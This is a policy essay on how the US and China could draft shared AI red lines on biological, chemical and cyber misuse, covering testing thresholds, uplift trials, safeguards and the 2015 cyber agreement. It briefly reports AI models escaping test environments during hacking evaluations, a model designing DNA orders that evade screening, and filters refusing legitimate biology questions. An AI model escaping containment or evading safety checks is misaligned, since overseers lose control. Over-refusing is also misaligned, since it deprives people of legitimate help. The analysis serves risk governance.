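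The Shanghai framework adds a yellow line, an early warning below the red one, at which developers add protection and oversight before they continue. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) had proposed yellow lines the previous December. One of the framework's red lines for biology is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents", and the prescribed tests include the benchmarks WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench. A high score on these benchmarks shows that a model can answer difficult biology questions, but not that it has crossed the red line by making a dangerous virus easier to obtain.

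Shanghai AI Laboratory tested models against the framework in July 2025. None crossed a red line, and none reached even the yellow line for cyberattacks, according to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). The cyber result was soon out of date, since Anthropic withheld Mythos nine months later. The framework is now at version 2.0. In August 2026 Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported that several models had crossed a key threshold on the organisation's risk monitor.

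Tse and colleagues, who work at Concordia and Z.ai, adapted the framework to open-weight models. They propose that testers measure what a well-resourced attacker could get a model to do by training it further, and they set the danger level lower than for a model that stays on its developer's servers. They also take into account a society's resilience, including its cyber defences and its checks on DNA orders, so the same model could be over the line in one country and under it in another. That is reasonable risk analysis, but two governments that wanted a common line would have to agree whose resilience to use.

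The Global Call asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. Its organisers don't endorse particular lines and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. The same six subjects, including weapons and offensive cyber capabilities, came up at each of the six workshops they have held since. But it is much easier to agree on subjects than on definitions, and governments will almost certainly miss the deadline. Trump told the UN in September that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that in late November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked member states to develop a framework for AI risks within a year. Even that target is almost a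 year later than the Global Call's deadline.

### Drafting a line that two testers could apply

Bioterrorism is an obvious subject for a first red line. American and Chinese experts who met in Beijing in November 2025 called for more cooperation against the misuse of modern bioscience by non-state groups, according to NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. A usable red line would let testers in each country examine the same model and reach the same verdict.

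A first draft might read, "No AI help for terrorists seeking biological weapons." The US and Chinese governments could readily endorse this, and voters would understand it. But it doesn't assign anyone a duty, and the two governments disagree about which groups are terrorists. "Help" is also undefined and could include explaining how a vaccine works.

A second attempt could read: "Each government will require its developers to prevent their models from helping non-state actors to make biological weapons." Under this wording, companies have a duty and governments are responsible for their compliance. The text no longer covers governments' own biological weapons programmes, but the Biological Weapons Convention already bans those.

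The new term also has different meanings in English and Chinese. The English version of the London statement defines a "non-state actor" as any person or body outside government with the "intent and capacity" to misuse AI. The official Chinese translation, which Tsinghua AIR published alongside it, describes actors without government authorisation. A private laboratory working on a government's secret orders might count under the English definition but not under the Chinese one. A tester can't apply either definition to an anonymous chatbot user.

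The drafters could base the red line on the answer instead of the person: "Models must refuse to give unauthorised users detailed, actionable help with making a biological weapon." Testers could then check a model by asking it questions and reading the replies, but some legitimate researchers would lose help until somebody authorised them. The World Economic Forum (2025) also notes that whether advice is effective depends on the user's intent and background knowledge. A sentence that means nothing to a novice may give a trained virologist the missing step, so two testers could disagree about the same reply. Testing refusals also measures a model's safeguards, which users can remove if the model is open-weight.

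The next step is to measure uplift: "A developer must not release a model that raises novices' success at agreed tasks by more than 15 percentage points, compared with novices who have only the internet." (The number is only for illustration.) Two testers could follow this text and reach opposite results, because it doesn't define "novice". Suppose the American tester recruits people who have never studied biology. Ten in 100 succeed with the internet and 30 in 100 with the model, a rise of 20 points, so the model is over the line. The Chinese tester recruits biology graduates, of whom 50 in 100 succeed without the model and 60 in 100 with it. The rise is 10 points, so the model passes.

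A version that they could apply in the same way would have to be much longer:

> Before a developer releases a frontier model, an approved tester will recruit 200 adults with no university training in biology and give each of them 40 hours for the same secret set of harmless planning tasks. Half may use the internet and the model, with its refusals switched off. The others may use the internet but no AI. If the model is open-weight, the tester will first train it to do the tasks as well as possible. If the model raises the success rate by more than 15 percentage points, the developer will not publish its weights, and will offer it online only with safeguards that pass an agreed attack test.

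The sentence about extra training sets part of the elicitation, the effort that testers put into drawing out a model's full ability. Without such a rule, a model would look safer if testers made less effort. The words "but no AI" matter because each new release would raise the starting point if the comparison group could use older models. Five releases in a row could then add 10 percentage points each, taking novices from 10% success to 60%, without any of them crossing the line.

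Chance would still produce disagreements. If 10% of people succeed without the model and 25% with it, a trial with 100 people in each group has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Two careful testers would reach opposite verdicts about half the time, because the model's true effect of 15 points is exactly on the line. Larger groups would narrow the margin but cost more. The drafters could also borrow the yellow line and treat any result between 5 and 25 points as a reason for more safeguards and a bigger trial.

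The long version has several drawbacks. It no longer mentions terrorists, and it relies on harmless tasks that only resemble the dangerous ones. It doesn't cover help for trained biologists, which the scientists in London also wanted governments to measure. It would restrict China more, because Chinese companies mostly publish their models' weights. Both testers would need the same secret tasks, and some might contain the kind of specialist biological knowledge that Singer thinks the two countries should not share. Presidents would probably sign something close to the first draft and leave the trial to a technical annex, which specialists could revise as models improve.

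### Exchange, parallel action or a bargain?

MacCarthy and Schonander would start by having government experts compare how they test for and reduce a few risks: cyberattacks, help with weapons, and errors that could badly damage critical infrastructure. They would not start with any of these drafts, and they rule out a treaty or even shared norms as a goal. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, whom they cite with approval, proposes "parallel" discussions and actions, in which neither government makes its own tests or restrictions conditional on the other's.

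The advantage of both approaches is that they involve no trade, so neither government can demand chips in return for a safety measure, and neither has to catch the other cheating. An honest exchange might also change minds. The Center for American Progress quotes Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, as calling candour about what Americans are observing "a huge way to influence China". She regards the Hugging Face attack as the most visceral evidence so far of what losing control of advanced AI could look like.

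Some Chinese experts want much the same thing. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that Xiao recommends technical exchanges on evaluation and a dialogue on terminology. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also favours exchanging evaluation methods, but says China would not accept frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". Even an American list of purely technical risks could draw this objection if Chinese experts had no part in writing it.

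Parallel action works only for steps that each side would take anyway. A ban on help with biological weapons mostly qualifies, because an American company that blocks such help makes Americans safer even if Chinese companies do nothing. The benefit is smaller in that case, since a terrorist can switch to a Chinese model. Slowing down development does not qualify, because a company that slows down may lose its customers to one that doesn't. Bessent made this argument on 8 September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Someone who thinks the main danger is the pace of development therefore has to favor a bargain between the two sides.

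Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, wants limits on both sides but would keep chip controls out of the talks. MacCarthy and Schonander quote him as proposing only "modest constraints" for the United States, and China has little reason to accept anything heavier. Each side would also need a way to check the other. The Center for American Progress discusses two conditions for talks that Chinese state television set out around the beginning of September. The conditions were that the two countries separate genuine security threats from ordinary technological competition, and that the United States first prove that any rules bind its own companies. The broadcaster also raised the possibility of "joint testing and possible regulation" of seriously harmful capabilities. Its post suggests that limits can at least be discussed in Beijing, although it is not an offer from the government.

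Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, wants red lines to be part of a system for managing crises. His list covers AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, model theft, and use by third parties. Several of these lines would bind the governments themselves and would work differently from the draft on biological weapons. By drawing a line on model theft, a government would tell its rival what would provoke a response. Evaluating a model could not show a breach, because the question would be who stole it. Both governments spy on each other, so they may prefer to leave such lines vague. Covering Triolo's whole list would probably take at least two texts, one on what states do and one on what companies release.

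The Center for American Progress had the most ambitious agenda for the September talks. It wanted the two governments to discuss "pacing", or moderating the speed of AI development so that people can keep control of it. It proposed five results: an emergency line, a definition of a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing down, a working group with a date, a declaration that both sides should publish research on controlling AI, and a joint statement by the presidents. The governments agreed on the incident channel and a further exchange of views. Their published texts do not include the other proposals.

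That outcome supports MacCarthy and Schonander's view of how much was possible in 2026. It is not evidence for their hope that exchanges will build enough trust for red lines later, since there is no public record yet of a technical exchange under the new dialogue. It is also hard in practice to hold exchanges first and define red lines later, because experts who compare tests have to decide which ability they are measuring and what result would worry them, and those decisions make up most of a capability threshold. It would make sense to write these definitions during the exchange and leave only the promise for later. A shared yellow line could come before a red one. As Sheehan suggests, each government would require more testing for its own reasons when a model reached that line, without having to trust the other to stop anything.

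## Where could a line on biological and chemical weapons be drawn?

People who want the United States and China to agree on a red line often start with biological and chemical weapons. Xiao calls biological misuse and cyber risks a logical starting point for the official talks. R. David Edelman, who has spent seven years in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security, discusses both as shared concerns in Brookings' *From Geneva*. Experts surveyed on topics for American-Chinese talks also ranked biological and chemical weapons high.

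Both countries have renounced these weapons by treaty, so neither would give up anything it admits to wanting by agreeing to a line. Neither gains if a terrorist group succeeds in using them. A company that refuses to help with weapons also loses very few customers. But the governments would still have to decide how much help from a model is too much, and there is little evidence to base that decision on.

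### What the two conventions forbid

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. The ban depends on purpose rather than a list of agents, so it also covers weapons designed with an AI model. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, takes a similar approach to toxic chemicals and also requires members to destroy their stocks. The United States and China belong to both treaties, which oblige governments to stop people on their territory from making such weapons.

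A red line on AI would therefore mostly extend duties that the two governments already have, but the treaties do not mention AI models. Suppose a company in one country releases a model, and someone in another country uses it to plan a chemical attack. The user has broken the law almost everywhere, but it is unclear whether the company has. The chemical treaty forbids helping "anyone" with a banned activity, which might cover the company, although the company could argue that it did not knowingly help. The biological treaty's ban on assistance is narrower and mentions only help to states, groups of states and international organisations. Neither treaty sets out how much testing a developer must do before releasing a model, or when a model is too dangerous to release.

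The two treaties also differ in how members check on each other. Inspectors visit chemical plants under the chemical treaty, but the biological treaty has no inspectors, and the United States rejected a draft system of checks in 2001. Trump told the UN in September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the biological treaty with the help of AI. The US government has publicly questioned for years whether China complies, and China has made similar accusations against the United States. An AI red line aimed at terrorists does not require the two countries to settle this dispute, but their suspicion matters again once their experts have to discuss exactly what they are testing for.

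### Known weapons and novel ones

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 uses two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known weapon and deploy it with catastrophic results. A model reaches CB-2 if it can substitute for the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a novel weapon. OpenAI's framework makes a similar distinction between "High" and "Critical" capability. Help with known weapons means more people could attempt an attack, while help with novel ones could produce a disease for which nobody has a vaccine.

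Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 and treats it as having reached CB-1. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology planning exercises, where the company considers anything above 0.80 notable. It scored 0.58 on a set of virology questions with images, while human experts averaged 0.22. Anthropic still writes that it is hard to be fully confident that the model is over the threshold, and that it applies the label as a precaution. A precautionary label is sensible for a company deciding whether to add filters, but it would be awkward in an agreement, because the other government would want to know whether the model had crossed the line.

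The human judges also disagreed. Anthropic asked specialists to develop attack scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, which indicates that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0.

Anthropic has become less certain that its models fall short of CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons. In June 2026 it judged that Mythos 5 fell short, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than before and thought that the model without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The later Mythos 5.1 also fell short. Its testers complained of weak original ideas, figures that turned out to be guesses, and mistakes that only an expert would catch.

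In one exercise, five teams used the model to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease in 16 hours. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, and three had biologists from other fields. The teams with specialists scored slightly higher on average, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs. Most participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. This suggests that a model can replace some scarce expertise, but the exercise was very small and writing a plan is only the first step.

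The newest public verdict is on Mythos 5.2, which came out in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that graders thought teams would need 15 working days to reproduce their results without the model, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, agrees that the model is probably below CB-2. He objects that Anthropic has not made clear how high the number would have to be to cross that line, and he doubts that the method would reveal a sudden jump in advance.

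That objection is more serious for two governments than for one company. A company can use its own judgement, but a rival government has no reason to trust that judgement. Companies also revise their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among its changes. An agreement that borrowed a company's definition would need a rule for handling such revisions. The essay *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes keeping CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on how far a model removes the bottlenecks in making a weapon. This approach might be easier to share because two panels could discuss one bottleneck at a time.

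In its July 2025 tests, Shanghai AI Laboratory could not rule out that most models had crossed its yellow line for biological and chemical risks. Anthropic had used nearly the same reasoning two months earlier, when it added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached its threshold for known weapons. The two organisations used different tests, so the similarity is only modest evidence that their thresholds match. Chinese companies have generally published much less than American ones about biological tests of their own models.

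A red line that forbids any model from helping with known weapons would come too late, because companies already sell models that they treat as having this ability. The governments could still require safeguards before companies release such models. They have more choice on novel weapons and could agree now, before either country has such a product to protect, that no company may release a model over the threshold for novel weapons.

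### What an eight-week trial found

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on whether beginners can carry out a model's instructions. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked for eight weeks, without instruction, in an equipped laboratory. They attempted five harmless tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

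Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Experts and professional forecasters had expected 27% and 12%. One of the trial's organisers, writing for the AI evaluation non-profit METR (2026), reports that several people lowered their estimates of the current risk somewhat after seeing the result.

The trial suggests that a large benefit for beginners is unlikely, but a moderate one is quite possible. So few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. On the easiest core task, growing healthy cells, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also got further through nearly every stage of the work. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI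 made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

The study could understate the risk from AI models because many participants made little use of what the models could do. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single model. The study could also overstate the risk, because the organisers supplied the materials and the laboratory, which a terrorist would have to obtain, and participants did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project.

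The benefit looks much larger in computer-based tests than in the laboratory. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), cites an experiment in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. The models were from about the same period as those in the laboratory trial, so newer models don't explain the gap. A shared red line would therefore also have to specify whether testers measure people's performance on a computer or in a laboratory. Computer-based tests are faster and cheaper, and they would probably put a model over the line earlier.

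More recent evidence is patchy. In November 2026 the American company Reflection AI published the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It describes a small trial in which novices wrote plans for making a dangerous virus, with help from either the company's Beam model or China's Kimi K3. Graders checked the plans for 14 necessary elements. Nobody tried the plans in a laboratory, and the result was not statistically significant. Reflection made this comparison to learn whether Beam would add to the danger from Kimi K3, which anyone can already download. That is a fair question for one company, but a shared standard that let the comparison group use older models would loosen with each release.

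The novices' lack of manual skill may also matter less as laboratories automate. *LabApprentice* (2026) describes runs in which Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and operated the programs for laboratory robots and instruments. Trained researchers designed those experiments and worked at the bench, so the work does not show that a novice could do the same. But it does mean that results from mid-2025 are a poor guide to what a well-equipped user could do at the end of 2026.

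The 2025 trial also did not test skilled people. The biosecurity review suggests that users with some university training in biology may gain more than beginners, because they ask better questions and notice wrong answers. METR's author expects trials with expert teams to be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at novel research is difficult to define. The evidence is therefore weakest for the novel-weapons threshold, where an error could do the most harm.

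Time is a bigger obstacle than money. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, a small sum for either government, but it occupied four people for more than a year, and companies launched four new frontier models during it. METR's author suggests running trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies use before each release. This works if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after a bad result, but not for an open-weight model.

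### Measures that both governments could require

Refusals and filters are the most familiar safeguards. Developers train a model to decline dangerous requests, and many add a classifier, a separate program that checks conversations and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model alone, without a classifier, has high refusal rates against prompts designed to trick it into helping with biological and other harms. These safeguards mainly stop people who use a model through its developer's servers. Someone who runs an open-weight model can remove them, which limits their value for most Chinese models.

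Filters also block legitimate work. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at first handed many biology questions to a weaker model, including questions from people trying to understand their own test results. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that cut these handovers by about 85%. The filters still cover research with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). If two governments required equally strict filters, they would have to agree on how much medical and scientific help to give up.

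Vetted access makes strict public filters more tolerable, although it stops nobody by itself. Approved organisations can use Anthropic's Mythos, which has fewer filters than Fable, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites biomedical researchers to apply. Somebody has to decide who is a legitimate researcher, and governments do not leave that decision entirely to companies. MacCarthy and Schonander report that in July 2026 the US government was restricting Mythos 5 to approved American users. China could set up a similar scheme for models that stay on a company's servers, but vetting researchers makes little sense for a model that anyone can download.

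Controlling the training data suits open-weight models better. A developer can leave out the most dangerous material, so that the model lacks the knowledge rather than just refusing to share it. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study by researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and elsewhere, tested this on small models. The models remained ignorant of the missing subject after extensive further training on it, and filtering barely reduced their general abilities. But they could still use dangerous information that a user supplied, so the method is weaker when a model can search the internet.

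On paper, China has gone further than the United States. In its AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding document from 2024, it advises developers to exclude sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from training. The United States has mostly left this decision to companies. It could easily match China's advice with a similarly worded recommendation, and Chinese companies could keep publishing model weights. The two governments would still need to know whether developers followed the advice.

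Screening DNA orders is a safeguard that doesn't depend on the AI model. Laboratories routinely buy DNA from companies that make it to order. A careful supplier compares each order with known dangerous sequences and checks that the customer is a genuine researcher. This can stop an attacker no matter which model they used, including one without safeguards. It does not prevent chemical weapons attacks, for which governments rely on controlling the sale of certain ingredients.

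Supplier screening of DNA orders can also fail. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could design orders that would pass screening and still work. The model met all the criteria for one of ten targets. Anthropic concluded that its models can evade some checks, but not reliably, and it doubts that the test predicts success in a real laboratory. Suppliers will probably have to improve their screening as models improve.

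Screening in the two countries has been fairly similar, and patchy. Members of an international industry group, including suppliers with operations in China, screen their orders voluntarily. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for requiring institutions with federal research funding to buy from suppliers that screen, a rule that would leave out many private buyers. China's Biosecurity Law gives the authorities broad powers over risky research, but as of 2025 suppliers still largely decided whether to screen individual orders. Screening is a good subject for matching rules because an attacker will look for the least careful supplier. A strict rule in one country is much less effective if a company in the other will fill the same order without checking it.

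### Testing for a danger without spreading it

An examiner has to know what a dangerous answer looks like to test whether a model gives one. A precise set of questions with a marking guide is therefore partly an instruction manual. If the examiners make the questions vague enough to publish, the test may no longer measure the ability that worries them.

Researchers deal with this in several ways. Hong and colleagues used harmless tasks, and an advisory board with experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks before authorising publication. In its exercise on crop disease, Anthropic asked for a defence instead of a weapon. It also removes some passages from the public version of its risk report. Each precaution makes the results harder for outsiders to interpret, but METR's author argues that policymakers need transparent methods to interpret trials properly.

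The problem is worse between rival governments. An American test would show Chinese officials which weapons the US government fears most and how much its scientists know about them. If China did have a secret weapons programme, as some American officials suspect, the test could help it. Chinese officials would have the same worry about showing their own questions to Americans. Even publishing a result carries a risk, because announcing that a certain open-weight model had crossed the line would tell terrorists which one to download.

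The two sides could compare thresholds without exchanging test questions. Each could run its own secret test on the same ten open-weight models and privately tell the other which ones it would place over the line. If both lists contained the same three models, that would be some evidence that the thresholds match. If the lists differed, the experts would have to explain why, which would be difficult without discussing the questions.

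## Why is a line on cyber misuse harder to draw?

The United States and China have both renounced biological and chemical weapons, but neither has renounced hacking. Both governments break into foreign computers to collect intelligence, and both want to be able to disrupt an enemy's systems in a war. If they agreed that no AI model may help with a cyberattack, each would give up something it uses and suspect the other of cheating.

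Governments rarely admit to cyber operations. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said China was "highly likely" to use AI frequently for hacking by 2028. Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry accused Britain of politicising cybersecurity and said the UN should write new rules on AI cyber risks. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Beijing has long called American objections to Chinese hacking hypocritical, especially since Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American spying.

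Defenders and attackers need the same skill. Someone repairing a hospital's software has to find the flaw in it first, and so does someone trying to extort money from the hospital. Biology has some of this overlap, but few people need to know how to make a virus more dangerous, while software companies look for flaws every day. *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* (Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues, 2015) quotes Chris Painter, then the State Department's coordinator for cyber issues, as saying he didn't know what a "cyberarm" was, because the same code could serve malicious, research or defensive purposes.

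Testers can measure hacking ability more directly than biological ability, by giving a model a copy of a real program and seeing whether it breaks in. (They also have to keep the model inside the copy, which several companies failed to do in 2026.) But a capability threshold is of limited use here, because a model that does well on the test would also be very good at defence, so a high score supports adding safeguards rather than imposing a ban.

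Attacks are also hard to attribute. An attacker can work through hacked computers in several countries and leave false clues. A victim's government may know the culprit from a spy or an intercepted message, but *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain*, a commentary by the law firm Akin Gump, points out that the government may not want to expose its source by showing its proof. Open-weight models make attribution even harder, since an attack that uses a Chinese model could come from anyone who has downloaded it.

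### How Claude Mythos revived the talks

Cyber risk nevertheless did more than any other danger to bring the two governments back to the subject of AI. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes three examples, which developers have since fixed. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, a 27-year-old flaw let an attacker crash any machine by connecting to it. In the video software FFmpeg, automated tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the flaw. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control.

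Anthropic shared the model only with defenders, through Project Glasswing. The project began with 11 partners (including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase) and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It wanted defenders to repair the worst flaws before other developers had similar models.

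MacCarthy and Schonander report that no Chinese institution took part and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. In comments translated in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, analysts in China for the consulting firm IDC objected that Chinese banks, energy companies and hospitals rely on much of the same open-source software but would have to find and repair the flaws themselves.

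The analysts were partly right. When Linux developers repair a flaw, they publish the repair, and a Chinese bank can install it like anyone else. But Glasswing's members hear about some flaws earlier. They can also search their own private software for flaws, and no outsider will do that for the Chinese bank. Even a short delay matters, because a published repair shows attackers where the flaw was.

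The United States has its own stake in China's cyber defences. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) cite an argument by Alex Yang and Angela Huyue Zhang that a cyberattack on Chinese manufacturing could hurt the world economy about as much as the COVID pandemic did. China has still not gained access to the latest American models. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the US government at first reserved Mythos 5 for approved American users, and Anthropic then began working with the government to add international partners. Triolo calls the idea of giving Chinese institutions the latest American models "politically radioactive".

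By September, AI-directed cyberattacks were at the top of the American agenda for Xi's visit, according to a Nikkei report cited in TNW's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports*. The American proposal was for AI companies in both countries to "police themselves" and share information to help stop attacks from spreading. American officials feared a Chinese model with the abilities of Mythos, and Chinese officials were privately anxious about Mythos itself. One person familiar with the talks thought Chinese leaders were too confident that their internet firewall would protect them. These accounts come from anonymous sources.

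### The 2015 agreement on commercial theft

The nearest precedent for a shared rule on cyber misuse is an understanding that Xi and President Barack Obama announced in September 2015, after more than a year of American pressure. In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking six American organisations in the nuclear, metals and solar industries. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions on foreign hackers, and shortly before Xi's visit he called the theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop".

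According to the White House fact sheet, which Brookings quotes, the two governments promised not to "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" if the theft was "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". They also promised to promptly answer each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity and to hold a high-level dialogue on cybercrime.

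They did not ban ordinary espionage. Under this wording, Chinese hackers could steal an American company's fighter jet plans for the Chinese air force, but not its airliner plans for a Chinese manufacturer. Xi was the first Chinese leader to recognise this American distinction, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2021). The promise mainly required China to change, because the US government had already decided not to spy for its companies, as The Diplomat's *Evaluating the US-China Cybersecurity Agreement, Part 1* (2017) explains.

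At first China seemed to change. The security company FireEye counted more than 70 intrusions by Chinese groups in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). But the decline began in mid-2014, over a year before Obama and Xi announced the agreement, so most of it is weak evidence that the agreement had an effect. FireEye's report, *Red Line Drawn*, lists 13 groups, probably based in China, that broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between late 2015 and mid-2016.

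FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected. A year after the agreement, the Council on Foreign Relations warned that the hackers might have become stealthier. It cited a senior Justice Department official who had seen fewer but more focused attacks. Some groups may have changed targets. The Russian company Kaspersky reported that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016.

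Some of Obama's officials credited their own pressure for the decline, according to MIT Technology Review. The Strategist's *Hacking for ca$h* summarises a later review, which found that the timing was probably a coincidence and that changes inside China had temporarily reduced commercial hacking. One was Xi's campaign against corruption, which probably made it riskier for officers to hack for private customers. The agreement can't have started the decline, but it may have helped to keep the numbers down for a while.

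It did influence other governments. China made similar promises to Britain, Australia and Canada, and the G20 accepted the same norm in November 2015.

Within three years, Americans disagreed about whether the agreement was still working. The US Trade Representative concluded in March 2018 that the theft had continued. Inside Cybersecurity quoted an analyst, Lewis, who replied that "most people think [the 2015 deal] is holding", and an industry source who said theft had "decreased but not gone away". That December the Justice Department charged two men it linked to China's Ministry of State Security, and said China had broken its promise. By then the two countries were in a trade war, so China had less to gain from keeping the United States happy. The agreement also included no way to settle disputes over breaches.

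The word "intent" in the agreement made violations almost impossible to prove. Suppose hackers copy an engine design from a company that supplies both fighters and airliners, and three years later a Chinese company sells a similar engine. China can reply that its military wanted the design and that the commercial engine is a coincidence. To prove otherwise, the United States would need documents from inside the Chinese government. The Washington think tank CNAS (2018) found fairly little evidence of intrusions that obviously broke the terms, partly because the terms were ambiguous. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety, calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable because neither side trusts the other to judge intent.

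A line on AI should therefore depend as little as possible on why someone acted. It should define a breach by something the other side can see, such as which system stopped working or whether a government answered a request for help.

### Four candidate lines

Negotiators would have to fit any red line with two existing sets of rules. In July 2015 a UN group of experts, including Americans and Chinese, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for what states should do online, and the General Assembly endorsed them later that year. The Obama-Xi fact sheet referred to the experts' report (Conventus Law, 2015). The norms don't mention AI, but they apply whatever tools a state uses.

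The other set is China's 2021 rules on software vulnerabilities, the flaws that attackers exploit. A company that learns of a flaw in its product must report it to the industry ministry within two days. Nobody may give unpublished details to any foreign organisation other than the product's maker, or publish tools made specifically to exploit flaws for harmful purposes.

#### No help for non-state attackers

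Both governments could endorse a ban on helping criminals and terrorists, who attack banks in both countries. Such a ban would also fit the UN norm that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts. But the two countries have not joined the same cybercrime treaty. The United States has ratified the Council of Europe's convention, which China has not signed. When the UN's newer convention opened for signature in October 2025, China signed it and the United States did not.

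It is hard to define what would count as crossing the line. Models receive many requests to find flaws in code, and the few from criminals look much like the rest. A ban on such help would have to include defensive work or depend on the user's intent. Some governments also use private contractors for hacking, so the same person might be a non-state attacker at one time and a government agent at another.

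The governments could instead require companies to check who gets the strongest hacking abilities. Anthropic has done this since October 2026 through a three-level access programme that lets qualifying security professionals use its models with fewer filters. A company would break the rule if it sold such access without checking the customer. A government would break it by failing to act within, say, three days of the other government reporting an attacker's account. An outsider could observe the government's breach, at least when the complaint includes good evidence.

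This arrangement, like vetted access for biologists, doesn't work for open-weight models. China's 2021 rules probably don't stop developers from publishing these models, since a general-purpose model is not a tool made specifically for attacks. The two governments would have to either exempt open-weight models, which would leave a large gap, or restrict their release.

#### No AI-directed attacks on power, finance or hospitals

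In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that hospitals and water plants were among the expected targets. A promise by governments not to attack such places would be popular, and states have already made most of that promise in the UN norms, under which a state should not intentionally damage infrastructure that serves the public if doing so would violate international law.

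That condition exempts wartime, when an army may want to cut the power to an enemy's bases. Neither military is likely to give up that option, so power grids would be the hardest to protect. Hospitals would be the easiest, since the laws of war already cover them. Banks might come next, because the two economies are so closely connected that an attacker would damage its own economy too.

If a hospital's computers fail, everyone can see the damage, so a line based on damage is much easier to check than the test in the 2015 agreement. But a state can also enter a network and wait. In February 2024, American agencies said that Chinese state hackers had entered energy, water and transport networks to prepare for disruption in a crisis. China denied this. The UN norm covers damage, so such intrusions arguably don't break it. A line that also covered entry would forbid a good deal of ordinary spying,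 and both governments would probably refuse it.

The words "AI-directed" would weaken the line. A victim can seldom tell whether a person or a model chose the commands, so an attacker could easily claim that a person did. Patients are also no safer when a person directs the attack. The two governments could write a stronger line by naming the protected places and not mentioning AI.

China's vulnerability rules specify what companies must report. The rules don't restrain state hackers, because they place no limit on what the intelligence services may do with a flaw once they know about it.

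#### No autonomous attack without a human decision

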